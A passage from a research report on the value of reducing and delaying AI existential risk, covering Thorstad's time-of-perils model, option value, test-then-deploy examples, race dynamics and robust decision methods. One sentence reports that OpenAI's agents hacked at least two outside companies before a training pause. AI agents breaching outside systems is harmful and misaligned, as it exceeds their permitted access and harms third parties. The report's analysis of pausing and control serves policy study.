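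Thorstad's result supports decisive solutions less than it first seems to. The value fv is proportional to f, so a measure that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth as much as one that removes all of it. Even a perfect safeguard that lasts a hundred years is worth only v if the danger returns next century.

Permanent cuts work differently. Cutting the risk by a fraction f in every century adds

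f/(1 − f) × v/r.

If the risk is 20 percent a century, a permanent cut of 10 percent adds about 0.56v, while a permanent cut of 90 percent adds 45v. The second cut, which is nearly a complete solution, is nine times as large as the first but worth 81 times as much.

It would have to cover more than AI, though. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, with AI alone at about 10 percent. If those figures held in every century, the future would be worth 5v. Permanently removing the AI risk would leave about 7.4 percent a century from everything else and raise that value to 12.5v. The gain would be only 7.5v because a catastrophe from another source would probably follow within a couple of thousand years.

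### The time of perils

Most people who think existential risk is high expect it to drop to a low level and stay there if humanity survives the current period. They think we are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, in which technology has made people powerful enough to destroy themselves before they have learned to manage it.

Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century afterwards. The safe future is worth S = v(1 − s)/s to those who reach it. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f now adds

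fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than fv. The second term is the extra chance of surviving this century, multiplied by the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries and by the value of the safe future.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent, so that f is 0.1. If the danger ends after this century and later risk is 0.1 percent, the first term is 0.02v and the second is 0.02 × 999v, for a total of about 20v. If later risk stays at 20 percent forever, the same cut adds 0.1v. The cut is therefore about 200 times as valuable when later risk is expected to fall.

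Thorstad's formula gives these values for the same cut when the dangerous period is longer or the later risk is different:

| Dangerous centuries | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2v | 20v | 200v |
| 2 | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 | 0.4v | 2.8v | 27v |
| 20 | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3v |
| 50 | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

A temporary cut in risk is worth a great deal only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. Both can expect a long and happy life if they survive. The first should devote a lot of resources to staying alive. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might as well enjoy the time left.

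### Existential security

Ord calls the safe state existential security and describes it in his 2020 book *The Precipice* as a place where risk "is low and stays low". Michael Aird's summary, *What is existential security?* (2020), explains why both conditions matter. At a constant risk of 1 percent a century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5 percent of the time it has already survived. If the risk instead started at 1 percent and fell by a tenth each century, the risks would add up to 10 percent over all time, leaving humanity a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

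Ord considers zero risk an impossible target, so he thinks of humanity as having a fixed budget of risk to spread over its whole future. The immediate task is to get through the present dangers, and the longer one is to build institutions and habits that keep later dangers small. Ord thinks the longer task may be easier than it sounds, because some work done now, such as learning how to manage existential risks, lowers the risk in many centuries.

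### Will the risk fall?

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has advised Open Philanthropy, thinks the period of high risk will probably end within a few centuries if civilization survives. *Duration of the time of perils* lists some of his reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detection and sterilization would stop engineered diseases, and countries not involved in a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter that followed. He also expects aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI.

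Thorstad doubts the usual arguments that the risk will fall. One is that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds its supporters vague about how greater wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Another is that people will settle other planets, which would help against asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks together at only one in ten thousand per century, and a colony on Mars would be poor protection from a hostile superintelligence.

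The argument Thorstad takes most seriously comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As societies get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should move workers and research into safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that in the model the risk comes from consumption, whereas pessimists think it comes from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers: a country that can deflect asteroids away from Earth can also deflect them towards it. And the model assumes that societies spend the optimal amount on safety, when each country would rather let others pay.

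Thorstad leaves out the argument that AI itself will end the time of perils, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap for anyone applying his result to AI. Much of the danger from AI is a step hazard, meaning that it comes from a single transition. If the move to superintelligence goes well, that part of the risk is over. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, are a danger for as long as countries keep them.

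A successful first step might not be enough to keep risk low. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, lists 18 premises behind a strong version of the claim that aligned AI would end the time of perils and open up an enormously valuable future. Five of them concern the fall in risk: aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks, it can stop misaligned AI, it stays aligned indefinitely, no bad actor ever controls it, and no unforeseen danger arrives first. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a reason to doubt several of these premises: superintelligence, he argues, would make dangerous technologies easier to create even if it never escaped human control.

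Bernard thinks it reasonable to give a low probability to all five premises about risk being true together. But even a low probability of a fall in risk can account for most of the expected value of reducing risk now. Suppose each premise independently has a 50 percent chance of being true, so the chance that all five hold is about 3 percent. If they all hold, cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent is worth 20v, and otherwise it is worth 0.1v. The average is about 0.7v, seven times the value under constant risk. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues more generally that Thorstad's conclusion holds only if the chance of reaching very low risk is close to zero.

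Readers of an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued over whether anyone could be so confident that risk won't fall. One pointed out that existential risk must have been low for most of history, or people would not be here. If it has recently jumped, the jump is not obviously more likely to be permanent than temporary. Another replied that a steady upward trend or rare sudden changes would favour a permanent jump, and that guessing without looking closely at technology was not worth much. The second reader is right that such guesses are worth little, but that uncertainty is a reason not to put the chance of a fall near zero.

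### Which partial actions gain most

If the danger is brief, a temporary measure can have a permanent effect. An agreement that lasts twenty years is enough if the dangerous step happens in that time and the agreement makes it safer. Measures that act directly on that step, such as alignment research, testing, and delay used for either, therefore gain the most value when risk is expected to fall.

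Delaying a danger is worth almost nothing if the delay doesn't reduce the risk that follows. One extra year before an unchanged risk is worth at most 0.01v, where v is the value of a century. If the year also lowers the risk from 20 percent to 18, it is worth about 20v, or 2,000 times as much.

Ending a long dangerous period sooner can be worth more than making one part of it safer. If the risk is 20 percent per century for five centuries and 0.1 percent per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk to 18 percent adds 8.3v, while shortening the period to four centuries adds about 82v. This is a reason to hurry only if hurrying is fairly safe, because the gain disappears if hurrying raises the risk in one of the four remaining centuries from 20 percent to 36 percent.

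Lasting reductions in risk during the safe period would be worth even more. If this is the only dangerous century, lowering the risk in every later century from 0.1 percent to about 0.098 percent is worth as much as cutting this century's risk from 20 percent to 18 percent. But hardly anything people do now will still be lowering risk in a thousand centuries. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be* extends Ord's model to include how long a reduction in risk lasts, which the original did not treat explicitly.

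### People now alive

Thorstad's result hardly matters to someone who cares mainly about people now alive, because most of the value it removes lies in later centuries. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* estimates that if everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years of life each. A risk of 20 percent in every century would shorten their expected remaining life by only about one year, so preventing a catastrophe today would still give them about 31 years each on average.

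On this view, pessimism also has the opposite effect. Halving a 20 percent risk saves ten times as many people now alive as halving a 2 percent risk. The same source assumes that the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent and that spending a billion dollars a year would lower it by a hundredth of its size, which gives an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved. If the risk were 20 percent and everything else stayed the same, the cost would be about $460.

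Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024), reach a similar conclusion using the methods that American agencies use to judge road safety and pollution rules. They assume that a $400 billion programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. That would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. Using a low official value of $7 million a life and a high discount rate, they value the benefit at $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

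The 0.1-point cut is a judgement, and nobody has measured the programme's effect. On these figures, the benefits to living Americans would still cover the programme's cost if the true cut were about 0.08 points. Only a small part of the money, perhaps $10 billion, would go to AI, so the calculation is little help in judging whether AI safety spending in particular is worthwhile.

It also assumes that the programme prevents a catastrophe rather than postponing it. If the same catastrophe came ten years later, people now alive would gain at most ten years each, less than a third of the 32.5 they would gain if it were prevented. The programme would then no longer cover its cost on Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures. But the figures they consider more realistic put the benefit of prevention at over 20 times the cost, so a ten-year delay would still be worth much more than the programme costs.

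## What is it worth to be able to stop later?

People can learn during a delay and change their minds, though this report has so far mostly treated delay as a single choice with a length fixed in advance. In the 1970s, economists began to put a value on the freedom to change one's mind when they asked how to judge irreversible projects, such as building on wild land.

### Choosing before or after the facts are in

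Suppose a landowner can preserve a valley or develop it, and development is permanent. Nobody knows how much people will value the wild valley in future. A conventional cost-benefit analysis averages the possible values and recommends development if it is worth more than preservation on average. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when the owner could learn more by waiting, this method overstates the value of developing now. In that case, an efficient policy will usually restrict development somewhat.

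Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduces the argument to two periods. If the owner preserves the valley now and decides again once the facts are in, the later decision is worth on average

E[max(preserve, develop)],

where E means the average over the possible futures. If the owner has to fix the later decision today, it is worth only

max(E[preserve], E[develop]).

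Suppose developing the valley later would be worth 50, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 90, with equal chances. An owner who must decide today would choose development and get 50. An owner who can wait to learn the value of preservation would get either 50 or 90, an average of 70. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value. It can't be negative, because the owner can always ignore what they learn.

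The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result in 1974. It is called the irreversibility effect, and it says that people who expect to know more before their next decision should take a less irreversible position today. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave participants investment choices of this kind, and the participants' behaviour strongly supported Henry's result. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails for people who strongly dislike uneven consumption over time.

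Business investment often has the same structure. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) points out that firms usually can't recover the money they spend on a factory, but they can delay building it. In their 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck describe a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year on the price will be either $300 or $100, with equal chances. At 10 percent interest, building now has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773, even though the firm gives up a year's sales.

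The extra $173 is the value of a real option. The name comes from its resemblance to a financial option, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy a share at a set price. Fisher stresses that waiting is valuable here only because the firm learns something and can still act on it. If the firm learned nothing, it would just lose the sales.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has an AI system with an 8 percent chance of being unsafe. Deploying it would bring the world a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000 if it isn't. Deploying now is therefore worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 1,000 = 12. The company could instead wait and test the system, at a loss of 5, and deploy it only if it passes.

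If the test catches a fraction q of unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, waiting is worth

92 − 80(1 − q) − 5 = 7 + 80q.

| Unsafe systems the test catches | Value of waiting | Gain over deploying now |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | 75 |
| Half | 47 | 35 |
| 6.25 percent | 12 | 0 |
| None | 7 | −5 |

Even a test that misses nine out of ten unsafe systems is worth waiting for, because it occasionally prevents a loss 200 times as large as the loss from waiting.

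The table shows two kinds of option value that people often confuse. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. For the perfect test it is 87 − 7 = 80. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to wait, which is 75 for the perfect test and zero when waiting isn't worthwhile. A test that catches 5 percent of unsafe systems has a quasi-option value of 4, but waiting costs 5, so the company should deploy now. A positive quasi-option value is therefore not enough to justify a delay.

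Real tests also reject some safe systems, and each percentage point of these false alarms lowers the value of waiting for the test by 0.92. A test that catches half of unsafe systems is no longer worth waiting for once it wrongly rejects about 38 percent of safe ones.

If an unsafe system would cause a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, deploying a system would not be worthwhile without a test, or even after it passed a test that catches half of unsafe systems. The test would have to catch about 98.9 percent of them before a pass justified deployment. When the possible loss is extinction, passing a mediocre test is therefore a very poor reason to release a system, although failing one can be a good reason to hold it back.

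### Will a bad result stop anything?

The example assumes that the company always obeys the test. If a bad result leads to a stop only with probability s, waiting is worth

7 + 80qs.

The product of q, the share of unsafe systems the test catches, and s, the chance that the company then stops, has to exceed 6.25 percent. If the test catches half of unsafe systems, s must be above 12.5 percent. Waiting is worth about 14 with an excellent test (q = 90 percent) at a company that stops one time in ten, but about 29 with a weak test (q = 30 percent) at a company that stops nine times in ten. Developers who improve only their tests may therefore gain less than they would by becoming more likely to act on the results.

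Nobody has measured s for a leading AI company. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for developers to pause together after dangerous test results, cites a survey of 51 experts. It reports that 98 percent agreed that AGI labs should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93 percent thought labs should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. These are opinions about what labs should do, which leaves open whether a lab with investors and a launch date would do it.

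At least one company has stopped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But by then OpenAI's agents had already hacked at least two outside companies. A company would find it much easier to explain away an ambiguous result from a private test.

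### How slowly should an economy adopt a risky technology?

The company in the example delays once, and the delay covers the whole system. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) studies an economy that can adopt a risky technology gradually.

In the model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one, such as AI, that makes output grow faster. The new technology may also turn out to be harmful. If a disaster reveals this, some of the sectors that have adopted it can't switch back, and they go on doing damage in proportion to how productive the technology has become. Society doesn't know at first whether a disaster is coming, but it becomes more optimistic with each year that passes without one.

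A planner who wanted the best result for society would have each sector switch to the new technology when the extra output outweighed the expected harm from being unable to switch back. Adoption would start with the least dangerous sectors. If the technology's growth advantage were large enough, adoption would speed up as people became more confident that it was safe.

Acemoglu and Lensman give a numerical example in which a new technology has a 20 percent chance, at the start, of leading to a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the new technology then can't switch back to the old one, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. The best plan takes about 40 years to bring the new technology into every sector if it grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years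 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. It would do more damage after a disaster, and when benefits keep growing far into the future, losing a few years of them at the start matters little. The estimated chance of a disaster also falls slowly. Under the model's learning rule, 20 years without one lower it from 20 percent to about 8 percent, and 40 years lower it to about 3 percent.

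Private firms would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the harm. They might also adopt it in the wrong order, since the uses that are worst for society can be very profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman find that a government could do better by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough.

The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative and depend on some strong assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society survives a disaster intact and can then abandon the technology wherever possible, that nobody does safety research, and that people learn about the danger at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. They acknowledge that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else could prevent misuse.

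### Some lessons come only from use

The economist Joshua Gans drops the last of those assumptions in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, regulators can discover harm only by letting people use AI, and wider use makes any harm more likely to show up. If regulators can then withdraw the technology, the chance to learn about harms is a reason to adopt it faster.

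There are two periods in the model. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if AI is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight people put on the second period. Adopting fully in the first period reveals the truth, so it is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b.

Suppose b is 1, d is 5 and δ is 0.9. Without any chance to learn, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20 percent. With learning and a way back, it is worthwhile up to about 32 percent. Society accepts an expected loss in the first period for the chance to use AI with confidence in the second. (Gans's published formula for this cut-off has a minus sign where his own payoffs require a plus.)

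Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, where people find out about harms without widespread use, as in Acemoglu and Lensman. The table below compares each case with having no chance to learn. An optimist is someone who would adopt AI even without learning anything, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists may adopt faster |
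| In the lab | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly; pessimists don't change |

Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't settle whether to wait. Charlier makes a similar point about the release of genetically modified organisms in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*. If people can learn only by making an irreversible commitment, the usual case for holding back can disappear.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can survive and respond to. His argument for faster adoption depends on a second period in which people use what they have learned, and there would be no such period if the first clear evidence of danger were an AI takeover.

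For AI, the value of waiting depends largely on which step people postpone. Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023 was that the models worth studying didn't exist yet, so q in the worked example would have been too low. But building a system, testing it in private and releasing it are separate steps, and a developer can learn a good deal from one before taking the next. Waiting is most informative when there is a relevant system to study, provided the developer can keep it contained.

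Gans adds that learning about a harm is of little use if regulators have no alternative to switch to. By then one design may be so far ahead of the others that switching is nearly impossible. He therefore recommends public funding for neglected AI designs to give regulators more choices later.

### Waiting to regulate

Opponents of early regulation also appeal to option value. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that regulators hold a real option because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know where the problems are. A law written in a rush to catch up with a new technology may target the wrong thing. Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds that US officials already have consumer protection powers, product recalls and more than 500 federal rules, standards and other documents that bear on AI.

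The argument's logic is sound. The OECD notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that a policy's costs, like the harm it is meant to prevent, can be irreversible. A company that rebuilds its systems to comply with a bad law doesn't get its money back when the law is repealed.

But waiting to regulate, unlike waiting to deploy, leaves the harm possible in the meantime. Suppose a danger has an 8 percent chance of being real and would cost 1,000, and that a rule costing 30 would prevent it. Passing the rule now is worth 80 − 30 = 50. If the legislature waits for a warning, it saves the 30 when the danger isn't real, but it prevents the harm only if the warning comes in time and leads to a law. Waiting is better only if the chance of that, when the danger is real, is at least 64 percent, compared with 6.25 percent in the deployment example.

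The more a rule costs, the more attractive waiting becomes. If the rule costs 70, waiting is better as long as the chance of acting in time is at least 13 percent. So Rinehart's argument is strongest against costly rules for harms that appear gradually, and much weaker against cheap rules for sudden harms.

Rinehart also writes that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. Detection needs tests, access to the systems and reports of incidents, and some companies may not provide these unless a law requires them. Detection also has to lead to a stop. Rules that gather information and build the power to intervene leave open whether to regulate more strictly later.

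### When waiting closes doors

Delay can itself do irreversible harm. People who die during it can't be brought back, and each year of waiting brings a chance that some other disaster strikes first, which the timing rule counts against delay. A cautious developer can also lose its lead permanently. When Anthropic spoke in favor of a slowdown in June 2026, it warned, in a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown merely let the least cautious developers catch up.

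Suppose, in the worked example, that waiting gives a careless rival a chance to deploy first, and that the rival's untested system has a 15 percent chance of being unsafe. Its deployment would be worth 85 − 150 = −65. With a test that catches half of unsafe systems, waiting is still better than deploying now if the rival has less than about a 30 percent chance of deploying first.

Advice to keep options open isn't useful unless it specifies which options. Someone who postponed every large change to preserve option value would have postponed the industrial revolution. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility comes in degrees and that delay can miss a window of opportunity. Delay can be better than acting now only if people expect to decide better later or expect the action itself to improve.

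### The suicide region

Fear of a rival can destroy the value of waiting altogether. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is aligned and the winner takes a prize V. Otherwise both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

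leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The leader's advantage over the follower is πV − I, which doesn't depend on D, the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose the system has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, the prize is 100, the cost is 10 and each player loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is −20 and the follower's is −100, so each player would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, the expected payoffs fall to −920 and −1,000, and leading is still better by 80.

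Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, the region runs from about 11 to 122. Below 11 the prize isn't worth racing for, and above 122 deployment has a positive expected value for the leader. A planner who counted both players' losses would require a prize of at least 233. A worse catastrophe widens the region, because it raises the upper limit without changing the lower one.

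A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If the rival's system has only an 80 percent chance of being aligned, following is worth −200, and the advantage of leading grows from 80 to 180. Several AI companies have used roughly this argument to justify their place in the race.

The catastrophe cancels out because Tan compares deploying with letting the rival deploy, and leaves out the case in which neither does. Suppose that case is worth zero, and that a player who waits expects the rival to deploy with probability z. In the first example, waiting is then worth −100z, which is better than the −20 from deploying if z is below 20 percent. With the catastrophe of 10,000, waiting is better if z is below 92 percent. So a worse catastrophe gives a player more reason to hold back, unless the rival is almost certain to deploy.

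Tan would reply that near-certainty is realistic, because his model describes a race already under way. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the choice to start racing. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. The two models differ mainly in whether each side can still influence what the other does, or at least find out what it is doing.

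This makes verification valuable. Tan accepts that a player who can see that its rival is far from deploying has no reason to rush and can weigh the risk again. Near the end of the race, though, the same information could lead a player who is behind to deploy an unsafe system before it loses. He therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the example, the follower would need to receive about 48 percent of the prize for the players to be as cautious as the planner. He also suggests requiring the deployer to post a deposit that it forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which nobody could pay, but smaller deposits would still narrow the suicide region.

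### Building the option before using it

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 described much the same problem. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown. They said society may need "the option to buy time".

The AI workers who signed the open letter wanted the American government's help in building tools to slow AI down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) says the tools are for use "if it ever becomes necessary". Mowshowitz reads the statement the same way in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), and thinks the distinction between preparing for a slowdown and asking for one explains why so many senior people could sign.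 Dean Ball of OpenAI, a signatory he quotes, said he didn't know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

In the worked example, tools of this kind would raise s, the chance that a bad result leads to a stop. Suppose a test catches half of unsafe systems, but competition is so fierce that a bad result stops deployment only 10 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 11, slightly less than the 12 from deploying now. If an agreement between rivals raised s to 50 percent, waiting would be worth 27. The agreement would improve the company's best option by 15, even though it would stop a deployment only 2 percent of the time. Someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary can therefore have good reason to spend resources on being able to arrange one.

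The ability to stop has to exist before anyone needs it. Mowshowitz argues that governments and companies won't have time to build trust, inspection methods and legal authority once the danger is plain. Until the Hugging Face breach, he favoured preparing for a slowdown but opposed forcing one, because he thought it would be premature and the available means were poor.

Soares thinks the statement is too soft. In comments that Mowshowitz reprints, he welcomes the admission that society might need to buy time but objects to how the signatories suggest using it. He considers human security measures futile once AI systems are rapidly improving themselves, and doubts that more oversight would solve the problem. In the example's terms, he expects q to be close to zero for superintelligence, which would mean that a pause followed by ordinary testing would achieve little. That is a reason to want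 the ability to stop for much longer, which would also require many of the same tools.

By September some politicians wanted to go beyond preparation. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing development. They want developers to work together until progress on safety has clearly overtaken progress on capabilities. This would turn the option into a commitment that ends when that condition is met, with no fixed end date.

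## How do methods for deep uncertainty choose an action, and are their rules sound?

Nobody knows most of the probabilities needed to judge whether delaying AI, testing it or keeping the power to stop it is worthwhile. Engineers and policy analysts face the same difficulty with reservoirs, flood walls and energy policy, and over the past few decades they have developed methods for choosing an action without starting from a forecast.

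Much of the benefit of methods for deep uncertainty comes from setting up the decision well. Standard decision theory, as Helgeson points out, starts from a finished list of actions and possible futures, whereas these methods include advice on how to draw up the list. They also include rules for choosing an action from it, but different rules often select different actions.

### Robust Decision Making

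Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed Robust Decision Making around the turn of the millennium. Like Boston's water planners, they start from a proposed plan and look for the conditions in which it would fail. They work in four steps:

1. Frame the choice. Decision-makers and analysts agree on their aims, the strategies open to them, the unknowns, and a model that connects strategies to results.
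2. Run each strategy through many simulated futures. Each future is one combination of values for the unknowns. It has to be plausible, but nobody has to say how likely it is.
3. Find the conditions in which a strategy fails. Algorithms search the results for a short description of the failures, such as "demand grows by a third and rainfall drops".
4. Revise the strategy to cope with those conditions, and test it again. The cycle ends when the improvements become small or the analysis becomes too expensive.

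In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) illustrate the method with a study from 2000. In that study, Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should add subsidies for cleaner technology to a carbon tax. They simulated a varied population of energy users who could learn about new technologies by adopting them. There were far too many possible combinations of inputs to run them all, so they used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 to represent the rest. In each simulated future, they measured a policy's regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy for that future. They found that adding subsidies could beat a tax alone if users had different preferences and either the technologies became cheaper with wider use or people learned a lot from using them.

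Robalino and Lempert used probabilities only near the end, when they worked out how likely serious climate damage and these market conditions would have to be for the combined policy to be the better choice. Moderate probabilities were enough. People who disagree about the exact probabilities can often still agree on whether they exceed such a threshold. Finally, they searched the inputs they had held fixed for a future that would overturn their advice, and found none.

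### Lima's water plan

Lima, Peru, is a desert city of almost 10 million people that gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had planned 12 large projects costing $2.3 billion and was considering two more for $400 million. It had based the plan on recent growth and past climate. But rainfall in the mountains that feed Lima's rivers could rise or fall, and migration to the city could speed up or level off.

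Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, tested the projects against many combinations of future demand and river flow. They found that the city didn't need all of them, and that the utility could save more than $600 million, a quarter of its investment costs. Even the full set would not guarantee enough water in every future, which led the utility to pay more attention to pricing and to reducing demand. The paper proposes starting now on the projects that are useful whatever happens, watching for specific signs in river flow, demand and the feasibility of particular projects, and building further projects only if those signs appear.

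So analysts could sort useful partial measures from wasteful ones even though no set of projects solved the whole problem and there was no agreed forecast. The evidence is limited because the saving is a model's estimate, the people who did the study also reported its influence, and nobody will know for decades whether Lima has enough water. Kalra and colleagues also had a working model of Lima's rivers and reservoirs, while nobody has a comparable model of how AI development leads to catastrophe. *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (World Bank, 2019) later used similar methods to test the utility's drought plan and its triggers.

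### One table, three answers

An invented example shows how much can depend on the rule for choosing an action. Suppose aligning superintelligence could be easy, middling or very hard, and people can do nothing, adopt a package of partial measures, or attempt a global halt. The first three columns of figures give humanity's percentage chance of survival.

| Action | Easy | Middling | Very hard | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
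|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 95 | 40 | 1 | 45.3 | 1 | 25 |
| Partial package | 94 | 65 | 3 | 54 | 3 | 12 |
| Attempted halt | 85 | 60 | 15 | 53.3 | 15 | 10 |

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) starts from a principle that decision theorists agree on, which is never to choose an action if another does at least as well in every case and better in some. The principle doesn't decide between the package and doing nothing, because doing nothing scores one point higher when alignment is easy. If the package did just as well in that case, every sensible rule would exclude doing nothing.

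Decision theorists disagree about how to choose between the actions that remain. Someone who gives the three cases equal weight would choose the package, which averages 54 percent, compared with 53.3 for the halt and 45.3 for doing nothing. This lead is so small that the halt comes out ahead if the chance that alignment is very hard rises from 33 percent to above 37 and the other two cases remain equally likely. Doing nothing is best only for someone at least 93 percent sure that alignment is easy, again with the other two cases equally likely.

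People who follow the worst-case rule, called maximin, compare only the lowest figure in each row and choose the option for which it is highest, which here is the halt, at 15 percent. They would still choose the halt if its chances were 16, 16 and 15 percent, although it would then be far worse than the package unless alignment was very hard. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine economics and climate, concludes that choices made this way are often too conservative.

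Minimax regret is less extreme. For each case, people work out how far each action falls short of the best one available, and then choose the action whose largest shortfall is smallest. The package falls short by 1, 0 and 12 points, and the halt by 10, 5 and 0. They would choose the halt, because its largest shortfall is 10 points and the package's is 12.

Robust rules therefore don't automatically favour partial action. They favour the halt in this example because it does much better when things go badly and not much worse otherwise. If attempting the halt were more dangerous, perhaps because it raised the risk of war, its first figure might be 80 instead of 85. Its largest regret would then be 15, and minimax regret would favour the package, though the worst-case rule would still favour the halt. Minimax regret would also favour the package if the halt's chance in the very hard case were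 12 percent instead of 15, so an analyst following Lempert's steps would look closely at how the halt might fail.

### Distance from a best guess

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim originated info-gap analysis for people who have a best guess but can't assign probabilities to how far off it might be. They set a minimum acceptable result, work out how wrong the guess could be before each action fell short of it, and choose the action that tolerates the largest error. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso call this robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?* (2011), and recommend it over maximising expected value when the probabilities are too uncertain.

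Suppose the best guess is that alignment is middling and the standard is a 50 percent chance of survival. Doing nothing fails at once, because it gives only 40. Now let h be the chance that alignment is very hard instead. The two remaining actions give

package: 65 − 62h

halt: 60 − 45h.

The package meets the standard until h reaches 24 percent, and the halt meets it until h reaches 22 percent, so the package is slightly more robust. If 40 percent is good enough, the limits become 40 percent for the package and 44 percent for the halt, and the halt becomes the more robust option.

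Critics have objected that info-gap analysis is only maximin under another name, since the user asks how bad things could get within a given distance of the guess. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* replies that such methods are new mainly in their advice on building models, finding options and deciding when to stop analysing, and less in their final rule. That is a fair defence of the wider method, but an action that survives small errors in the guess may still fail badly if the guess is far from the truth, as it could be for AI.

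### Plans with triggers

People using adaptive pathways decide what to do now, what to do later, and which observations will make them switch. The method suits problems like planning London's flood defences along the Thames, where building the walls too low may let the sea flood historic parts of the city and building them too high wastes billions of pounds. Planners could raise the walls moderately and decide in advance what sea level will trigger the next round of building.

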